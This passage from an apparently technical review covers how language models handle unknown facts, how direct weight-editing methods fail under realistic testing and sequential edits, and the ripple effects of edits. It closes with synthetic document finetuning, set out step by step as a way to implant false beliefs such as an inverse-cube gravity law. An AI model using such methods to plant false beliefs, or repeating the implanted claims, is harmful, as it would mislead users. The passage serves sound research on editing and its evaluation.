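However, a model could also pass by declining every question about an unfamiliar name, because it would usually be wrong about such people, so passing would not show that it can tell which facts it lacks. To separate familiarity from knowledge, researchers need to ask about familiar names for facts the model never learned. They could write many documents about the jobs, home towns and families of invented people and train two copies of a model on them, including the people's birthdays in only one copy's documents.

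The names would then be equally familiar to both copies. If the decision to answer depends only on whether the name is familiar, the copy that never saw the birthdays should invent them about as often as the other copy states them. If it depends on whether the model has stored the fact, the copy that never saw the birthdays should decline to give one but still answer questions about the same person's job. That pattern would also need to hold for wordings and types of question that the developers did not use when they trained the model to abstain, because Moon's experiments show how easily a change of format can undo such training.

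Researchers with access to the model's internal vectors could look for a signal that distinguishes the missing birthday from the known job, and then remove it. If the model began to invent birthdays but answered other questions as before, its refusals would have depended on that signal. Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar experiment with names, in which blocking the unknown-name direction reduced refusals. Nobody has yet published the equivalent for single facts in a model as large as those people now use.

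## Whether edited facts hold up and what else they damage

A model that recognized every gap in its knowledge would still state outdated facts until someone corrected them. Researchers can make such corrections by editing the weights directly, but many fail when the edited model answers in the ordinary way, and a long series of edits can ruin the model. Published success rates are high, but most come from tests in which the model never has to write a whole answer by itself.

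### Correcting real mistakes

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected 19,249 questions from three existing sets: real Google searches, trivia questions and SimpleQA. A typical question is who Grete Stern married (Horacio Coppola). They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the questions and edited only the facts each model got wrong, which left 10,213 to 12,715 questions per model. Every edit started from a fresh copy of the model.

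They compared six methods, including ROME and MEMIT. Of the others, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and MEND trains a second network to predict useful weight changes. GRACE and WISE store new facts in components added to the model. Under the usual test, success averaged 95.6% across all methods and models, excluding MEND on Llama 3, where it doesn't work. Under ordinary question answering, it averaged 38.9%. The better-known figure of 38.5% covers the six methods on Llama 2 alone.

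Harder questions explain little of this drop. When only the testing method changed, average success on the older collections also fell, from about 96% to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

### How a wrong answer can pass the usual test

One of the questions asks who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the right answer is Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. Suppose that an edited model, left to itself, would answer "Wilhelm Wien", the name of a later winner. Suppose also that each name is a single token. The usual test relies on teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, whatever it would have written itself:

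| What the model receives | Its prediction | Correct token |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Wilhelm | Wilhelm |
| The question and "Wilhelm" | Wien | Conrad |
| The question and "Wilhelm Conrad" | Röntgen | Röntgen |

Two of the three predictions match, so the model scores 67% even though its answer would have named the wrong physicist. The last match is weak evidence of a successful edit, because a model trained on many texts containing Röntgen's full name can complete it whatever the question.

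The usual test also cuts off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any problems in the text that follows. In a real example from Yang and colleagues, an edited model correctly gave Röntgen's name but then kept repeating it. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

To separate these effects, the researchers took 3,000 of the questions and changed how they tested the edited Llama 3, one step at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

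| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| A short instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| The model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

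More than half of ROME's total loss comes from the last step, so the low averages slightly understate how often the new fact is in the model. The judge's instructions treat a repeated answer as wrong, even though someone who read Röntgen's name three times would still learn who won. The last row is a fair measure of whether the model is fit for use. Even with the output cut at the right length, ROME failed on more than a fifth of the questions.

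### A thousand edits to the same model

People who maintain a model would need to correct new mistakes as they turn up, which researchers call sequential editing. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another to the same copy of a model, average success under ordinary question answering fell to 9.3%. One editing method, FT-M, averaged 40.5%, and without it the overall average is below 3%. Neither ROME nor MEMIT exceeded 0.2% on any of the three models.

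FT-M kept many of the new facts but changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. After the 1,000 edits, only 7.2% of those answers were preserved in Llama 2 and 0.4% in Llama 3. GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but taught the models only about 2% of the new facts. A single ROME edit had left at least 92% of the answers to these unrelated questions intact.

Later edits also undo earlier ones. The researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits to Llama 3 in five batches of 20, retesting every earlier batch after each new one. The first batch's success rate started high but fell sharply as more batches were added, and later batches worked less well from the outset.

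MEMIT did best when it received all the edits in one batch, because its formula can then balance all the new facts against each other. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) confirms that batch editing still works after 10,000 edits, while the leading sequential methods do much worse. It also derives a sequential algorithm that produces, after every edit, the same model that one large batch would have. Corrections made one at a time would then work as well as corrections made together. Batch editing would still have other weaknesses, since none of the batch sizes that Yang and colleagues tried reached a 30% success rate on 1,000 edits.

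### How the damage builds up

The small shifts that each edit causes for subjects with overlapping keys can accumulate. If Δ<sub>t</sub> is the change that edit *t* makes to a weight matrix, the size of the total change after *T* edits, called its norm, is given by

$$\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta_t\|^2 + 2\sum_{t<k}\langle\Delta_t,\Delta_k\rangle$$

The last term measures how much pairs of updates point in the same direction. If 1,000 equally large updates are all perpendicular to each other, this term is zero and the total is about 32 times as large as one update. If they all point the same way, the total is 1,000 times as large as one update.

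*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements showing that common editing methods control both the size of their updates and the angle between consecutive updates poorly. Over 20,000 edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit's individual updates grew steadily larger. When plain fine-tuning was used to edit GPT-J, consecutive updates were far from perpendicular.

A second explanation concerns directions in which a model's internal vectors normally hardly vary. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compare the change *c<sub>k</sub>* that an edit causes along direction *k* with the usual size of the vectors along it:

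$$R_k = \frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here σ<sub>k</sub> measures the total variation along the direction over *n* examples. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors vary about 40 million times as much along the strongest direction as along the weakest. A change that would be negligible along the strongest direction can therefore be enormous relative to the variation along the weakest. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, the largest relative changes were in the weak directions.

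It is less clear that these changes cause the failures, since the model may make little use of a direction along which its vectors barely vary. For ROME and MEMIT, success fell as the relative changes grew, with rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96, but AlphaEdit showed no significant correlation. Both quantities also change as edits accumulate, so they could be correlated without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis.

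### Representation shattering

An experiment with an artificial world shows more clearly how one edit can damage other facts. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, invented 2,048 entities and arranged them in three rings, each a different random ordering of all the entities. Each fact states which entity is one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another in a given ring, which makes 24 relations. The researchers trained a small two-layer model on random walks through these facts. They held some relations back, so that the model had to infer, for example, an entity's clockwise neighbour from facts about anticlockwise neighbours.

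Before any edit, the model recalled between 94% and 99% of the facts in each ring and did about as well on the relations it had to infer. Its internal vectors, plotted in two dimensions, formed a ring in the right order. Nishi and colleagues then used ROME to correct single facts the model had learned wrongly. On average, a correction lowered recall by about 22 percentage points, when it should have raised accuracy slightly. Recall fell in the other two rings as well as the edited one.

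They also inserted false facts. When the false answer was one place away from the true one, recall of the facts that ROME was supposed to preserve fell by about 2 points. When it was two places away, recall fell by 67 points. To measure what had happened inside the model, the researchers calculated the distances between the vectors of all pairs of entities, before the edit (*D*<sub>0</sub>) and after it (*D*\*):

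$$R(D_*) = \frac{\|D_*-D_0\|}{\|D_0\|}$$

A value of zero means that every distance stayed the same. The average rose from about 1.8 for false answers one place away to about 28 for those four places away, and in the drawings the ring fell apart. The researchers call this representation shattering. Among the corrections, the measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy (*r*² = 0.905).

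This is probably because the model works out many facts at once from the shape of the whole ring, instead of storing each position separately, and because the entities share weights. An edit that forces one entity far from its place therefore distorts the shape that the others depend on.

To check a real model, the researchers used MEMIT to make 36 false edits about the months in Llama 3 8B, for example that July comes eight months after January. The months also form a ring in this model's vectors. The further the false answers were from the true ones, the more the ring deformed and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. These edits all involve one small, tightly connected set of facts, while most facts that need correcting, such as a birthday, don't belong to such a regular structure. A two-layer network probably also has less room to absorb an edit than a model with billions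 of weights, where a single edit usually does little visible harm. Even so, a correction that makes a model less accurate counts against the editing method.

### Side effects that locality tests miss

How much harm researchers find depends on how they measure locality. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that the usual tests compare an edited model with an answer key when they should compare it with the same model before the edit. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B matched the key on only about 33% of 2,000 ZsRE locality questions, so the other two-thirds test whether an edit preserves knowledge the model never had.

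Teacher forcing hides this problem too. The unedited model predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens correctly on questions where it agreed with the answer key, and 37.6% where it didn't. These scores are so close that teacher-forced accuracy can't show much about whether an edit made the model lose knowledge.

CounterFact's locality test has a different weakness. It only measures whether the old answer is still more probable than the new one. After 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3, that score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but Liu and colleagues found that the model's most probable next token stayed the same for only 76.8% of the questions. On ZsRE, the usual locality score even rose, from 38.5% to 43.4%, although the most probable token stayed the same for fewer than half of the questions. The edits had probably taught the model ZsRE's style of short answers.

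Comparing next tokens can exaggerate the damage, since a model may begin the same answer with "The" instead of a name. Liu and colleagues accept that one token does not capture a whole answer, but their measure does respond to real differences between edits. When they varied the strength of MEMIT's protection of old facts by a factor of 10,000, next-token agreement ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%, while the usual CounterFact score stayed between 87.1% and 89.7%.

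Even a better score needs enough test questions. Suppose an edit changes the answer to one in every 1,000 unrelated questions. If a model can answer ten million such questions, that is 10,000 changed answers, but a test of ten random questions has only about a 1% chance of including any of them. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 questions. Random questions also tend to miss the similar subjects that an edit is most likely to disturb. Yang and colleagues paired each edit with one random question from ZsRE, such as when London's clock tower was built. That question would not show whether an edit about Grete Stern had changed the model's answers about other photographers.

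### Methods that claim up to two million edits

Several recent methods remain stable over far longer sequences of edits. *UltraEdit* (2025) describes a method that makes up to two million edits with stable performance, and Ma and colleagues' StableEdit builds on it. For each new fact, both methods compute the direction in which a layer's output would have to move. Part of this direction is common to most edits and would push the weights the same way every time, so the methods subtract a running average of these directions from each new one and rescale the remainder. StableEdit also starts with some practice edits to make the running average reliable. Its updates then stay about the same size and nearly perpendicular to each other, which should prevent damage from accumulating.

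The table shows the scores for Llama 3 8B after 20,000 edits from ZsRE, in steps of 100.

| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8% | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1% | 81.2% | 26.3% |
| UltraEdit | 90.1% | 87.4% | 49.5% |
| StableEdit | 90.6% | 88.4% | 48.2% |

After 500,000 edits based on real changes to Wikidata, StableEdit still scored 72.4% on edited prompts and 66.9% on paraphrases. In a separate test, Llama 3 kept nearly all of its ability on five general language tasks through 30,000 edits. StableEdit took 0.10 seconds per edit, compared with 6.02 for AlphaEdit.

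This is good evidence that collapse is avoidable, but weaker evidence that the edited models answer correctly. Ma and colleagues used the standard scores, and they concede that matching tokens may not fully capture the effect of an edit. The score on unrelated questions in the table also rose by about nine points, which is a reason for caution because an edit that left everything else alone would not have changed it. Liu and colleagues saw a similar rise on ZsRE when most of the model's next tokens had changed.

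Liu and colleagues also tested RLEdit, another method that normalizes its updates with running statistics. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, the model's usual locality score had fallen by only two points, but its most probable next token was the same as before editing for just 1.7% of questions. The test may be unfair to RLEdit, which was designed for sequential edits, because all the edits were made in one batch. It still shows that a model's locality score can barely change even when almost all of its top predictions on the test questions do.

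More realistic tests of these methods are rare. *UltraEdit* used a language model as a judge only on ZsRE, because of the cost, and not after two million edits. *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples of correct answers about early and recent edits after 20,000 sequential edits, but too few to establish a success rate. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) examines AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit for what it calls surface compliance, in which a model writes the new answer when asked but doesn't pick it from a list of options.

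Under a stricter test, performance can drop after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests whether a model given several edits about the same subject uses the new facts when it follows instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the proposed method's overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Models that think before they answer

A model that reasons before answering has more chances to revert to the old fact. An edit makes the new answer likely right after a prompt like the one used for editing, but the model may write hundreds of words of reasoning first, and any of them can lead it back to what it learned in training.

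Ren and colleagues tested edits on a version of Llama 8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The model answered freely, and another language model judged its answers. After single edits, it gave the new answer 43% of the time with AlphaEdit and 36% with ROME. After a sequence of edits, it did so 46% of the time with AlphaEdit and 1% with ROME. A simple retrieval system that did not change the weights reached 85% for single edits and 90% for a sequence. In the cases the researchers examined, the edited model often produced the right next token but then recalled the outdated fact as it reasoned, or invented an explanation to reconcile the two.

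AlphaEdit did little harm to the model's mathematical ability, even after 100 edits, whereas ROME reduced it almost to zero. But AlphaEdit's locality score fell from 15.5% to 8% over the sequence of edits. The unedited model's low score suggests that this test, too, relies on an answer key, but a drop by half is hard to dismiss. *CRANE* (2026) describes related failures in thinking models that also process images, and argues that they went unnoticed because the standard tests never check the reasoning. It proposes using retrieval instead of changing the weights for each new fact.

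### What would make a weight edit trustworthy

Database software makes corrections in transactions, groups of changes that it applies either completely or not at all. An administrator can list the rows that a transaction will change before running it. Some databases also update other rows automatically, following rules in the database's definition that anyone with access can read. Testing is still useful, but nobody has to ask thousands of unrelated questions to check whether correcting Turing's place of death has changed someone else's.

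Every prompt passes through the edited matrix, so we can't list all the answers a weight edit changes, even though we can list all the weights it changes. Undoing an edit is also difficult once others have followed it. Restoring a saved copy of the weights from before the edit removes every later correction too, and subtracting only the old edit may disrupt later ones, which the method computed with the old edit in place.

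Better test results could still justify trusting direct weight edits. A good first step would be to run Yang and colleagues' test on a model after 20,000 StableEdit edits, letting the model generate each answer until it stops on its own. If the edited model gave the new answer more than 90% of the time, for both early and late edits, that would overturn the most damaging result against this approach. Researchers would then need to compare whole answers before and after the edits on tens of thousands of questions, many about similar subjects, using only questions that the unedited model answers consistently. Almost none of those answers should change in meaning.

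The model should also generate reasoning before it answers and be much larger than the ones in these experiments, which had at most 14 billion weights. It should be compared with a retrieval system given the same corrections. If the two performed equally well, editing would be justified in some uses, because an edited model answers as fast as the original, while retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every question.

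## What else should change when one fact changes

When the footballer Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami in 2023, his league, home stadium and country of residence also changed, but his nationality and birthday did not. Correcting a fact in a model's weights should likewise change the facts that depend on it and leave the others as they were. Researchers use the term "ripple effects" for the changes in related facts that an edit should cause, and for those it causes wrongly.

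A well-designed database handles most of this with a single change. One table links each player to a club, and another links each club to its league and stadium. Messi's league isn't stored with his name. The software looks up his club and then that club's league, so correcting the club also corrects the league. His nationality has its own column and stays the same.

This works only because a designer decided which facts depend on which. If players' countries of residence are in a separate column, Messi's entry will still be France until someone changes it. A rule that copies the country from the club would fix his record but would be wrong for a player who lives across the border from his club.

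### The six criteria of RippleEdits

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) defines the ripple effect of an edit as all the facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world after the edit. The number of these facts varies a lot. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince affects few other facts, but moving Rome from Italy to France would also change which country the Colosseum is in and which language is spoken in the city.

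The RippleEdits benchmark tests facts up to two links away from the edit. The table shows the benchmark's six criteria applied to an edit that falsely makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince.

| Criterion | What the edited model should do |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Give Carminowe's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling |
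| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson, Prince's full name |
| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling of Prince |
| Relation specificity | Still name the same mother for Prince |

The researchers chose 54 relations from Wikidata and wrote rules by hand for how each affects the others. They then collected 2,000 recent changes to Wikidata and made 2,000 false edits, half of them about well-known subjects. They scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand.

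ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the type of edit. Well-known subjects were especially hard. On GPT-J, ROME's score for logical generalization was 54% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for well-known ones, probably because many more facts depend on a well-known one. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing the weights. On LLaMA 7B, it scored an average of 29 percentage points higher than ROME.

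An edited model that fails such a question usually gives no answer or a new wrong one, rather than the old answer. In 200 failures by LLaMA after editing with ROME, the model wrote something like "unknown" 45% of the time, gave a wrong or unrelated answer 34.5% of the time, and kept the old answer 20.5% of the time.

### Why preserved facts do not imply consistent ones

Newer editing methods still do badly at logical generalization. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) made 100 single edits about well-known subjects from RippleEdits. Park and Jo (2026) ran a similar test and scored only the successful edits, which made up 44% of the total for MEMIT on LLaMA 3.

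| Criterion | AlphaEdit (2025) | MEMIT (2025) | MEMIT on LLaMA 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21% | 19% | 19% |
| Compositionality I | 48% | 26% | 45% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Preservation | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Relation specificity | 60% | 22% | 65% |

MEMIT's 7% for preservation is probably not typical. In the 2026 test, MEMIT scored 100% for preservation on both LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5, and 99% of its edits on Qwen2.5 succeeded. The two tests may have treated failed edits differently. MEMIT's low score for logical generalization is more reliable, since it was 19% in both tests and only 6% on Qwen2.5.

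AlphaEdit's perfect preservation score is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because RippleEdits has only about one preservation question for every two edits of this kind and accepts any one of the other siblings as a correct answer. AlphaEdit scored only 60% on relation specificity, which covers the subject's other facts. So it can add a name to a list without losing the rest, but it often disturbs other facts about the same person and rarely produces the changes that should follow from the edit.

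This is partly because these methods change a layer's output for one key, taken at the end of the subject's name. The model processes text from left to right, so the key for "Messi" is the same whether the prompt continues with "plays for" or "is a citizen of". A prompt about his nationality therefore gets the full change, and the answer stays the same only if later layers don't react to it.

Facts about other subjects, by contrast, change too little. An edit to Prince's siblings barely changes the output at the name "Carminowe", so it does little to make the model name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. AlphaEdit makes such changes even harder because it protects the keys of old facts whether or not those facts should change. When a question describes Prince without naming him, the edited key may never occur in the layers that the edit changed, which could explain the zeros for compositionality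 II.

Missing knowledge is not the main cause. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, point out that some RippleEdits questions depend on other facts that the model may not know. When they removed those questions, logical generalization on Llama 3 8B hardly changed, at 19.5% compared with 19.3%. (They used a variant of MEMIT for this test.)

One solution is to give the model explicit rules, much as a database designer would. Researchers mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, used a language model to judge which ones generally hold, and selected some of those by hand. One rule is that the First Lady of the United States is the president's spouse. When someone edits the president, the system queries the model for the new president's spouse, then edits both facts together. This raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%. The success rate of the original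 edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0% because MEMIT handles multiple edits about the same subject poorly, but a variant of MEMIT avoided most of that loss.

### Moving some neighbours and keeping others still

Editing more facts also creates more opportunities to damage related facts. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both effects by dividing the facts related to each edit into those that should change and those that should stay the same. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

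The researchers compared these rates with how similar the facts' keys were. Facts that should change did so most often when their keys were moderately similar to the edited fact's key. Very similar keys made it harder to give each fact its own new answer. Facts that should stay the same were damaged more when their keys were more similar to the edited fact's key. The researchers did not vary the similarity themselves, so these results are correlations.

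Their method, JNO, plans all the changes together before it touches the weights. For each fact *i* that should change, including the edited fact itself, it looks for an output *v<sub>i</sub>* that minimizes

$$-\sum_i \log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha\sum_i (1+d_i)\,\|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 + \beta\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}\,\|v_i - v_j\|^2$$

- The first term makes each output produce its new answer, *o<sub>i</sub>*\*.
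- The second keeps each change small. It is stricter when *d<sub>i</sub>*, the highest similarity between the fact's key and any key to be preserved, is large.
- The third keeps the outputs of facts with similar keys close together, because a single matrix can't easily turn nearly equal keys into very different outputs. The weight *s<sub>ij</sub>* is larger the closer the two keys are.

The constants α and β set how much the last two terms count. JNO cancels the edit if the planned outputs still don't make the new answers likely enough. Otherwise it changes the weights with AlphaEdit's projection.

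JNO improved all five ripple scores on 839 edits about well-known subjects. The table compares its results on LLaMA 3 8B with the best score among nine other methods on each measure.

| Measure | Best other method | JNO |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the edit itself | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 63.1% | 72.1% |
| Relation specificity | 58.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 49.7% | 63.8% |

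JNO cancelled 3.7% of the edits, and the scores include those cancelled edits. Without the cancellation step, JNO still led on all three ripple measures in the table, but by a smaller margin.

Much of the progress on logical generalization probably comes from listing the facts that should change. In this comparison, the other methods also edited those facts directly, and AlphaEdit reached 60.5%, compared with 21% in Park and colleagues' test of single edits. Joint planning then added about 12 points. But the list has to be right, and when Huang and colleagues audited 200 of the neighbourhoods built for RippleEdits, 7.5% contained an invalid or conflicting fact.

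Questions that depend on a chain of facts, including the edited one, are even harder. MQuAKE, a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, uses questions with two, three or four links, such as one about the city where Messi's club has its stadium. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), editing methods generally do worse as the number of links increases.

Unwanted changes can also reach further than RippleEdits checks. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that an update could turn right answers into wrong ones up to five links away from the updated fact, and that this long-range damage was more persistent in larger models. Researchers may be able to predict some of the damage. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) estimates which facts an edit will disturb from how entangled they are in the model's internal vectors. Its estimates correlated with the actual changes 62%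 more strongly, on average, than those of an earlier method.

### When nobody can say what should change

All of these scores depend on knowing the right answer after an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that the right answer is often undefined. They connect editing to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational person should change their beliefs given new information. The classical theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. In this theory, revision means adding a new belief while keeping the whole set consistent (*From Doyle to AGM*, 2026). There are usually several ways to do that, and philosophers have not agreed on how to choose between them.

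Suppose we edit a model after a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country. A benchmark that tests Obama's nationality after this edit needs one correct answer, or at least a probability for each possibility, and the edit doesn't supply them. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. It can arise from ordinary edits. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, he could live in any number of other places.

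RippleEdits has the same problem. In its illustration, Prince gains a new sibling, Carminowe, and his mother is supposed to stay the same. Yet one of its rules, as Cohen and colleagues describe them, infers a person's mother from a sibling's mother, so the edit should change Prince's mother to Carminowe's mother. Dong and colleagues discuss a similar case in which an edit makes two people siblings, and either could take the other's father, depending on who adopted whom. Their system can represent both possibilities, but someone still has to choose between them.

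Edits also lack context. The instruction to change Messi's club to Inter Miami is the same whether he has moved or the old record was wrong. If he has moved, Paris Saint-Germain is a former club where he still won titles, but if the record was wrong, he may never have played there. Hase and colleagues add that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or evidence. A model should accept a correction from its developer but may need to resist the same statement from an untrustworthy user.

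Even with full context, the right conclusion depends on background beliefs. Suppose every raven anyone has seen is black and only one object in the world remains unseen. Learning that this object is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the same apple is almost no evidence for that. Two rational people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fact, so judging a model's conclusion would require knowing what else it treats as true.

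It is also unclear whether we should expect a language model to keep its answers consistent. If a model is like an agent with its own beliefs, contradictions left after an edit are a failure of reasoning. If it is more like a database, the people who maintain it are responsible for consistency. Or a model may imitate many different authors, so that an edit may change what it writes in one author's style but not in another's. Hase and colleagues note that later training rewards truthful and consistent answers, which makes a model more like an agent, but nobody knows by how much.

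### A test against an exact Bayesian reasoner

Hase and colleagues built an artificial world so that nobody could dispute the right answers. They took people, places and other subjects from Wikidata and specified how some facts depend on others. For example, where people studied affects their likely occupation. They then generated 204 million tokens of text containing 100,000 true facts and trained a model with 83 million weights on it. The model memorized more than 90% of the facts.

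They compared this model with a Bayesian reasoner, a program that calculates exact probabilities from the same text. To find a person's likely occupation, the reasoner considers every place where they might have studied:

$$P(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} P(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\,P(\text{school})$$

For example, suppose an edit makes the reasoner 95% sure that someone attended a school where 80% of former students are architects. If they went elsewhere, the chance that they are an architect is 10%. The overall probability is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 76.5%.

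The researchers created 5,000 test edits and applied them with a form of fine-tuning that makes a rank-one change to MLP matrices. The table covers edits that should also change a second fact about the same subject, and shows how often the model's answer matched the reasoner's most probable answer.

| Fact | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The second fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
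| The same kinds of fact about another subject | 91% and 98% | 90% and 98% |

One edit to the model changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In this artificial world, her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's output didn't reflect this. The model also didn't affirm the statement that the new fact about her education "is true".

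The right answers behind the 1% figure were fully defined, so vague questions can't be the only reason that edits fail to spread. The result may not apply to larger models, though. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their small model lacked some basic logical abilities, and they tested only one editing method. Their world is also simpler than ours. In it, people's occupations depend only on where they studied, so a correction to Coates's education overrides everything the text contained about her job. In real life, someone who learned that she had attended a different university would normally still rely on any direct evidence about her job.

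### Corrections with a clear answer

Supporters of editing can reply that most practical corrections are narrow and have well-defined consequences that someone can check. Developers usually need to correct a birthday or replace the name of a chancellor, and few need to make Obama and Trudeau compatriots. Hase and colleagues also consider editing necessary, and they suggest testing it on facts newer than a model's training data.

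This reply works well for isolated details and for real events whose consequences are already on record. Little depends on an isolated detail, such as a person's date of birth or Turing's place of death, apart from simple calculations such as a person's age. As an example of a real event, when Friedrich Merz became chancellor, the party of Germany's head of government changed but the country's capital did not, and we can establish both without a theory of belief revision.

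The reply doesn't cover imaginary changes, which make up half of RippleEdits. One example marries Bill Gates to Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who died centuries before he was born, and it is hard to say when either of them should then have lived. The reply also doesn't cover facts with only probable consequences. If biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, the chance that it is venomous should change, but experts may disagree about how much. Other claims are too vague to correct, such as the statement, in a dataset researchers have used for editing, that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck.

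Correcting one fact can also change others that should stay the same. In Park and colleagues' test, the editing method AlphaEdit disturbed about 40% of the other facts about the same subject, so correcting a person's birthday might also change their nationality.

A benchmark made only of real events from after a model's training data ended could settle how far the reply holds. RippleEdits includes 2,000 recent changes, but they date from 2022 and 2023, so they are probably in current models' training data. For each new event, researchers would compare records from before and after it to find which related facts changed and which stayed the same, leaving out any that remain uncertain. They would also test facts about the past, since an edited model should still name the right person when asked who was chancellor before Merz. They would score failed edits as failures.

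They would then compare three ways of making each correction: editing only the central fact, editing it along with every other fact that should change, and putting the new fact in the prompt. If the first gave the right answers throughout, a narrow edit would be enough for events of this kind. If only the second did, developers would have to maintain a list of dependencies outside the model, as database designers already do. If both edits did clearly worse than the prompt, uncertainty about what else should change could not explain the gap, because every question would have a recorded answer.

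## Whether training on many documents changes a fact more thoroughly

Someone who edits a model's weights directly has to list every other fact that should change too. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) relies on ordinary training to change those other facts. Researchers generate thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, along with its causes and consequences, and train the model on them as if they were part of its original data.

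Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of the method in *Believe It or Not*. Most of the claims they implanted were false, which makes for a good test because the model is unlikely to have learned them anywhere else. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

### How the documents change the model

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. In the world of the cake claim, professional bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
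2. A language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for each type. It writes 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and revises them once. This costs roughly $80 per claim.
3. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web texts without the tag.
4. They fine-tune a finished chat model to predict the next token of this mixture, as in pretraining, but leave the tag itself out of the loss.

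The description in the first step settles questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be as long if gravity weakened with the cube of distance. Hase and colleagues argued that edits often have no single right set of consequences. SDF makes someone choose the consequences and write them down, though it doesn't solve that problem.

The fine-tuning adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix it changes:

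$$\hat{W} = W + BA$$

*B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, so the change has a rank of at most 64. ROME computes its rank-one change from a formula, while SDF trains *B* and *A* over thousands of small steps. When Slocum and colleagues limited SDF to rank one, it did much worse after one pass through the documents but worked well after ten. The amount of training therefore seems to matter more than the rank.

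### Testing 24 false claims

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims by how plausible the model would find them beforehand.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
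| Event after the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

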